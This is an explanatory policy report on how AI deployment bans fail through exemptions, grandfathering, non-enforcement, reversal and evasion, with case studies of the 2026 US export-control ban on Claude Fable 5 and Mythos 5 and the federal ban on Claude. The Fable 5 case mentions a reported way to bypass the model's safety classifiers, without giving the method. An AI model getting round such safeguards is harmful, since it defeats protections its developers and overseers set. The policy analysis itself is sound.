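# Do Bans on Deploying AI Systems Last? Exemptions, Reversals and Evasion

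## What a deployment ban is and how one can fail

A deployment ban is a binding order or law that forbids offering or using a given AI system, either entirely or for certain users or purposes. Governments have imposed such bans on chatbots, facial recognition software and frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for every customer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026).

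Most prohibitions are narrower than that. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) counted 127 provisions that prohibit something in general-purpose AI across twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the European Union. Of these, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The difference affects enforcement, because an inspector can test for a capability before release but can detect a forbidden use only after it has happened. Only about half of the use prohibitions and a fifth of the capability prohibitions are in binding law, so many of the 127 are drafts or recommendations rather than bans.

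### Measures that resemble a ban

Unlike a ban on development, a deployment ban does not forbid training a system. The finished model remains, and unless the order covers internal use, the developer may keep running and improving it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the most severe risks, since people can easily copy a finished model and run it unseen. Courts and regulators sometimes require deletion as well as banning use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an order that barred a retailer from using facial recognition for five years and gave it forty-five days to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

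A duty to test or report is weaker than a ban, because the developer may sell its model after examining it or disclosing something about it. Some arrangements are voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but Schwab and colleagues note that it has no power to compel changes based on what it finds. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) describes a US executive order that asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners get them.

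A company's own pause can have the same effect on customers as a ban, but the company can end it whenever it likes. Gold also reports that Anthropic at first released its Mythos model only to a group of key partners. When Anthropic decided to widen access, it did not need the consent of any outside authority.

### Five ways a ban weakens

Suppose that a country forbids employers to rank job applicants with AI. The ban can lose force in five ways.

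- An exemption is permission for named users or purposes to continue what the ban forbids to others. The labour ministry lets hospitals go on ranking applicants because they are short of nurses.
- Grandfathering leaves systems already in use or on the market outside the ban, for a time or for good. An employer that bought its software before January may keep it until the contract runs out.
- Non-enforcement means that the ban stays in law but the responsible authority does not apply it. The labour inspectorate receives four hundred complaints and opens no case.
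- Reversal is the lifting, repeal or annulment of the ban by a government, legislature or court. A new parliament strikes the ban out in its first budget.
- Evasion is continued use that breaks the ban, or that escapes its wording while defeating its purpose. A supermarket chain renames its ranking tool a "scheduling assistant" and goes on hiring from the top of the list.

Many bans also allow a phase-out period, during which existing use can continue. This delays the ban without narrowing it, as long as the authority keeps to the deadline.

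Exemptions, grandfathering and reversals usually leave a public text. Non-enforcement and evasion often leave no record, so a ban can look intact for years after people have stopped obeying it. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. Among those that do address detection, over half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and just 14 percent name another monitor. Absolute prohibitions are less likely than conditional ones to address detection. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 name no means of detection, because they tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing. The mapping covers what the texts provide for, not what officials do, so detection may be better or worse in practice. A low count of violations is poor evidence of compliance when nobody is responsible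 for looking for them.

### Where a government can apply a ban

An AI system depends on a chain of companies and machines between its developer and its users, and a government can intervene at several points along it.

The most direct target of a ban is the developer of a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers and that users reach over the internet. Only one company has to obey, and access can end everywhere within hours. But the developer can't cut off only the forbidden users unless it can identify them. Anthropic took its models offline for everyone because it could not distinguish users by nationality, according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. A developer with no staff or assets in the country that issued the order may also ignore it.

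Cloud companies, which rent out the computers, can then act in the developer's place. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they can already suspend an account, restrict a customer's supply of AI chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model. To use these powers against particular customers, a host must know who they are. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for identity checks on companies that rent computing power for advanced AI development, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. A cloud company cannot stop a model that runs on someone else's machines, and a rule that covers only the largest clouds misses smaller hosts.

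Removing a chatbot from a country's app store stops new downloads there, but it normally leaves installed copies working and the website open. Network operators can block the website too. Japan Today reports that China blocks access to the most capable Western models. Users can get around many such blocks with a virtual private network, a service that routes their traffic through another country, so the blocks mainly affect people who would not take the trouble.

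A ban can also bind users directly. In October 2026 the US government ordered most of its civilian agencies to remove the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and technology built with them, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Such a ban is easier to enforce than one on private individuals, because agencies can inspect their own computers and discipline their own staff. No authority can monitor what people do at home as closely, and prosecuting them one by one is slow and unpopular.

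A deployment ban is hardest to enforce against models that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The publisher can take the file down and cloud hosts can refuse to run it, but neither step recalls existing copies. Running a single copy takes relatively little computing power, which makes it extremely difficult to find the computer it runs on, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out. Ordering people to delete the weights is also hard to enforce, because an outsider cannot readily confirm deletion and further training can make a derivative of the model hard to recognise, as *The Law of Stop* observes. A ban can still be enforced against services sold openly, because a business with millions of customers needs many machines and a public address.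 How much the use that escapes the ban matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the most capable models.

Chips are the slowest point at which to enforce a ban. For years the United States relied on export controls aimed at chips and tools rather than at access to AI itself, as Republic World's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) notes. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or persons. A few companies dominate the chip supply chain, so chip sales are easier to control than copies of a file. Withholding chips can limit how large a model a buyer trains and how many people the buyer serves. It does not affect chips already delivered, and it cannot separate a forbidden use from a permitted one on the same machine. Engineers have proposed chips that an authority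 could disable remotely, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, and new chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones.

### Why opponents organise better than beneficiaries

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gave the standard explanation of why a small group can prevail over a large one in a democracy. When a group wins a favourable policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. A member of a large group therefore does best to leave the campaign to others, and if most members reason this way, there is no campaign. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry on the theory, Olson (2008) calculates that a member who acts alone for the group receives a tenth of the resulting benefit if the group has ten identical members, and a millionth if it has a million.

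In a hypothetical example, a ban costs three companies $100 million each and gives ten million people protection worth $50 each. The public gains $500 million and the companies lose $300 million, so the ban is worth having. Yet each company has reason to spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists, while no member of the public has reason to spend even $50, since one contribution would change nothing. The imbalance is greater when a ban covers a single company's product. Olson described such a firm as a group of one, which doesn't have to wait for partners and can readily hire people in Washington who know how to help it.

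Large groups can organise if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Trade unions and professional associations have them, so a ban that protects actors or nurses may have a durable lobby behind it. A company that gains from a ban on a competitor's system also has a concentrated interest in keeping the ban.

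Olson also limited his argument. He wrote that particular industries win tax loopholes and favourable tariffs, but that American business as a whole had failed to stop social-welfare legislation and progressive taxation. He attributed this failure to business facing other organised groups on questions that divide a nation, and to its being too large to organise well. If the same pattern holds for AI, companies should find it easier to win a narrow exemption or a grandfathering clause, which few voters notice, than to get a popular ban openly repealed.

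### When evasion pays

Companies that fail to change a ban can still disobey it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, this reduces to a short condition. Evasion pays when

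g > p × f

where g is the gain from evasion, p the probability of a penalty and f its size.

Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year more with a banned system than without it. The regulator investigates one firm in ten each year and imposes a $10 million fine on every violator it finds. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million a year, so the firm gains $1 million by evading the ban. Either doubling the fine to $20 million or investigating one firm in five would make the firm break even.

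Mistakes shift the balance back. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, show that wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both reduce deterrence, the latter because a firm that may pay a fine anyway gains less by obeying. If a is the share of investigated violators who go free and c the share of investigated innocent firms that the regulator fines, the condition becomes

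g > p × (1 − a − c) × f

If a is 20 percent and c is 10 percent, the $20 million fine deters only as much as a $14 million fine would without errors, and evasion is profitable again. Such errors are likely wherever an inspector cannot easily tell a banned system from a lawful one.

The usual recommendation in this literature is a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If evasion does $5 million of harm and the regulator catches one violator in ten, the fine should be $50 million. Polinsky and Shavell intend such a fine to allow violations whose gain exceeds the harm. To stop all use, a government must instead set the fine higher than the largest gain any firm could make divided by the probability of detection. But firms can't pay more than they own, so a start-up with $3 million in assets and a one-in-ten chance of being caught faces an expected penalty of at most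 $300,000, whatever the statute provides. Raising the probability of detection increases the expected penalty without requiring a larger fine, and Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity.

The condition leaves out several pressures on real companies. Customers and investors may leave a firm after a small fine. Managers who would risk the company's money may not risk prison, and criminal liability can also deter people who couldn't pay a large fine. A bank, a defence contractor or a chip exporter needs government licences for the rest of its business, and losing one could cost more than any fine. These pressures make large, well-known companies more likely to comply than the condition implies. They have much less effect on an anonymous reseller or a buyer abroad who holds no licence.

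### What to ask of each ban

The same five questions apply to bans on chatbots, police cameras, chips and refrigerants. The first is how long the ban ran at full force, before the first broad exemption, lapse in enforcement or repeal. The second is what share of the forbidden use stopped. Answering it requires counts from before and after the ban, which authorities may never have made. The third is where the rest of the use went. The ban worked as intended if users moved to a safer product, but the public may be worse off than before if they moved to an unmonitored copy. The fourth is who obtained exemptions and how much of the original use they accounted for, since one exemption for the largest user can outweigh a hundred small ones. The fifth is what ended the ban or kept it in place, such as a court, an election, a lobby or a cheap substitute.

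A ban's duration alone can mislead about whether it succeeded. Suppose a regulator suspends a chatbot until its maker keeps children out, and lifts the suspension after six weeks because the company has installed an age check that works. The ban was short but met its purpose. If the regulator instead lifts it after six weeks because the company threatened to close its local office, and children use the chatbot as before, the company has defeated the ban. Both events count as reversals, and the official announcements may read much alike, since a regulator that gave in has good reason to claim success. To tell them apart, readers need to know the condition the authority set at the start and have some evidence, preferably from outside the authority, of what had changed by the end. Some cases will remain mixed because the company made part of the change and the regulator settled for it under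 pressure.

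## The 18-day American ban on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving powerful models to organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. These safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

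At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that by the next day a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter.

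The order did not bar American citizens from using either model. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for every customer within hours. Its other models stayed available. A newsletter from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the order tantamount to a blanket ban.

### Two accounts of the trigger

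Both sides agree that the dispute began when the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much danger the report revealed.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

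Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models.

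Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its statement of 12 June it called the vulnerabilities in the demonstration minor and previously known. By the end of the month it had tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every model it tried could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, because its main product was off the market. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

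*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds two claims about what triggered the ban. A security researcher who saw the underlying work described it as defensive research and disputed that it was a bypass. According to a single-source report, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

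The disagreement is partly about what would justify a ban. Hoefer distinguishes between a test of incremental risk, based on whether a model lets an adversary do anything new, and a test of capability, based only on whether the model has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good defence under the first test but irrelevant to the second. Hoefer's argument for the capability test is that a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills.

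The government's case is stronger if its concern was Mythos itself rather than the few vulnerabilities in the demonstration. A small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is unusually dangerous, because the next gap may be larger. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks many forbidden abilities at once. It also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, and that recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

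### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler testified that such letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, and that no interagency review took place in this case.

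For the letter to apply to someone typing a question to Fable 5, four things had to be true:

1. The model is "technology" that export law covers.
2. Letting a person use the model "releases" that technology.
3. A release to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States.
4. The department has a ground for requiring a licence for that export.

The third point is the most settled. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, contain a doctrine of "deemed exports". If an American company gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, this legally counts as an export to Canada.

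Commerce cited two provisions as grounds for the licence requirement, both explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, and the firm calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

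Treating a model as technology was also new. The regulations cover information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. A January 2025 rule would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concentrates on the hardest step, the claim that access releases the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the same view of remote access to software. All three remained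 on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access within export law, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

Commerce would probably reply, the essay in Harvard Law Review acknowledges, that access to a model may give away the technology after all. A rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct ordinary software's source code, with much work, from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make a program's release an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a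 model one.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more favourable to the government, calling its authority plausible. He found that model weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff. Controlling the models' outputs might also be lawful, since instructions for a cyberattack could count as information needed to use controlled equipment. But this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such outputs, which was the fact in dispute.

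Rozenshtein published on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg printed the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, which draws on the letter's text, notes that it names the two models and does not mention individual outputs. This makes it harder to use the output theory to defend the order as Commerce wrote it.

On 23 June Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to annul the order, partly on the ground that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential". Anthropic's spokesperson instead thanked the administration for working to resolve the situation quickly. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic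 Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. The court therefore never ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the department can claim again that it is.

### Who lost access and who objected

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled commercial model to hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also took a defensive tool away from some of the people the government wanted to protect. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that it affected the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends government networks, and which was using the latest version of Mythos. Companies that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems were also affected. Rozenshtein warned that a rule against foreign staff could even shut out researchers Anthropic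 needed to repair the safeguards.

By 15 June a group of cybersecurity experts had written to the government asking it to reverse the order. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only organisations that desperately needed to test their own code. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the White House had chosen voluntary review and then, ten days later, used the fastest and least accountable power it had. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI.

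Some competitors used the ban as a selling point. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own systems. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concluded that Chinese competitors gained ground. These judgements about reputation and marketing do not establish how many customers left, or whether those who did came back in July.

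The published accounts also report no evasion. Both models were hosted, so once Anthropic had switched them off, a VPN or a false address could not restore access. People could still use other models, and if Anthropic's tests are right, several of those had the abilities described in the Amazon report.

### Exemption on 26 June, lifting on 30 June

The government first eased the ban on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Nextgov reports that around 100 organisations could regain access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says over 100, including federal agencies. Anthropic described its partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical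 infrastructure.

Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted a filter. A bank or power company on the list could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, while a small firm such as Legion was still waiting.

On the evening of 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained a restricted product, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad.

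Reuters saw the letter in which Lutnick announced that the ban was being lifted, and Sobhan lists the conditions. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

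Anthropic announced more specific promises of its own. Before releasing a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also notify them of significant bypasses, assign staff to work beside government testers and set aside computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would then take and how easily others could discover the technique. A bypass that gives users only what weaker models already offer would score low on added ability, so adopting the scale would favour Anthropic's side of the June dispute.

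The only technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

### Did pressure defeat the ban?

One reading is that the government gave in. The order had angered security experts, customers and allies, its legal basis was weak, and a plaintiff had already sued. After 18 days both models were available again to the same kinds of users, and Bove describes the market as back to where it was before the government intervened. Rozenshtein had observed on 15 June that the administration, too, wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

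Yet nobody has produced evidence from inside the government that any of these pressures led it to lift the ban. The exemption came three days after Legion sued, but the department had been negotiating with Anthropic since before the suit. Anthropic was under pressure too. According to Politico, whose report Bove cites, it had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors would ignore the risk that the government might shut down its main product. By the end of June, Anthropic had made changes that, according to Sacks, it had resisted before the ban.

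The other reading is that the ban achieved its purpose. If the purpose was, as Sacks said, to make Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the model, the government succeeded. The company closed the reported bypass almost completely and accepted closer supervision. CAISI's tests offer some outside support for this reading, though only Anthropic's account of them is cited here. The company says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but it also says this verdict covered the old safeguards as well as the new. If the government's own testers thought so highly of the safeguards in place on 12 June, the emergency is harder to explain.

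If the ban was meant to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, the purpose given in the legal citations, it achieved much less. Foreigners could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, and the published conditions include no nationality check. Anthropic must report malicious activity, but this helps only after someone has noticed it. If weaker models can produce everything in the Amazon report, blocking Fable 5 from producing it does very little to hinder an attacker.

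The evidence suggests a bargain more than a surrender. The government got the repair it had reportedly asked for, along with new commitments, and explicitly threatened to repeat the ban. Anthropic got its product back in under three weeks. Several of the commitments extended work the company was already doing, since it had shared models with government testers for nearly two years. The episode is weak evidence about how long an American ban could last against determined resistance, because Anthropic had a repair to offer and both sides wanted to settle.

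### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the administration restricted another frontier model without issuing an order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI judged that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the critical level for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one.

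OpenAI's limited preview began on 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption. OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave its views, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The company called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

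The two cases lasted about the same time and ended after similar contact with officials, but the GPT-5.6 restriction caused far less disruption. The public had never had the model, so nobody's work was suddenly interrupted. OpenAI also knew who its preview customers were, whereas Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The GPT-5.6 arrangement was not a deployment ban as this report uses the term, because OpenAI was not obliged to accept it.

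It is less clear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a White House official as saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. But OpenAI was deciding two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the voluntary path. The ban on Anthropic may not have been what persuaded OpenAI, however, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June.

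Critics saw a licensing system without rules. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the regime "informal" and said it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Under such a system, a company waiting on the government has no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal.

### The executive order of 2 June and the procedure since

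The voluntary path came from an executive order that President Trump signed a week before Anthropic released the two models. The order was weakened before he signed it, when no binding rule yet existed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the ceremony. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order settled on 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

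Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may then give the government early access to it and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive it next. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, among others, had 60 days to design this framework.

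The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. This gives the agencies that run the framework no new power, but it does not bar mandatory licensing, as the White House official who spoke to Axios took it to do. Another clause preserves each department's existing legal authority. Lutnick relied on export law when he wrote to Anthropic ten days later, so he did not need any authority from the order. The voluntary framework therefore offers a company no legal protection against another "is informed" letter.

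CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the government did not disclose the test metrics or when companies would begin. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) observes that the large companies had read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government treats competitors alike,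 or whether a developer that skipped the review failed to do something the government expected.

The administration then added a lighter arrangement, a one-page Accord that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed with the White House on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although the president called it "morally binding". Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public promise. It also points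 out that the Accord leaves open when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene, the points on which Anthropic and the Commerce Department had clashed in June.

When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These steps govern how companies supervise themselves and do not require them to wait for the government before releasing a model.

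Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial changes, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had a review before 9 June, with a time limit and written recommendations to answer. In mid-November the bill was before two House committees, and government testing remained voluntary.

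## The ban on Claude in the US federal government

On 27 February 2026, fifteen weeks before the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The ban restricted the government's own offices, while companies and private users could keep using Claude. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government computer systems. Courts have since struck down most of these measures, but the Pentagon and its contractors are still barred from using Claude in military work.

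### The dispute over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its terms of use were looser than those for the public and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not then regard these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

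In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, acting within the law, should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that their concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time when it needed an exception. A commander could hardly rely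 on that during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic answered that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because Congress had not written existing law with AI in mind. It also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill. It said that, to its knowledge, the two limits had never affected a government mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

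The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means to enforce the terms. This weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto over operations, but it also means the limits protected the public only as far as the Pentagon chose to honour them.

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He called the two threats contradictory, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second as a necessity.

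### The orders of February and March

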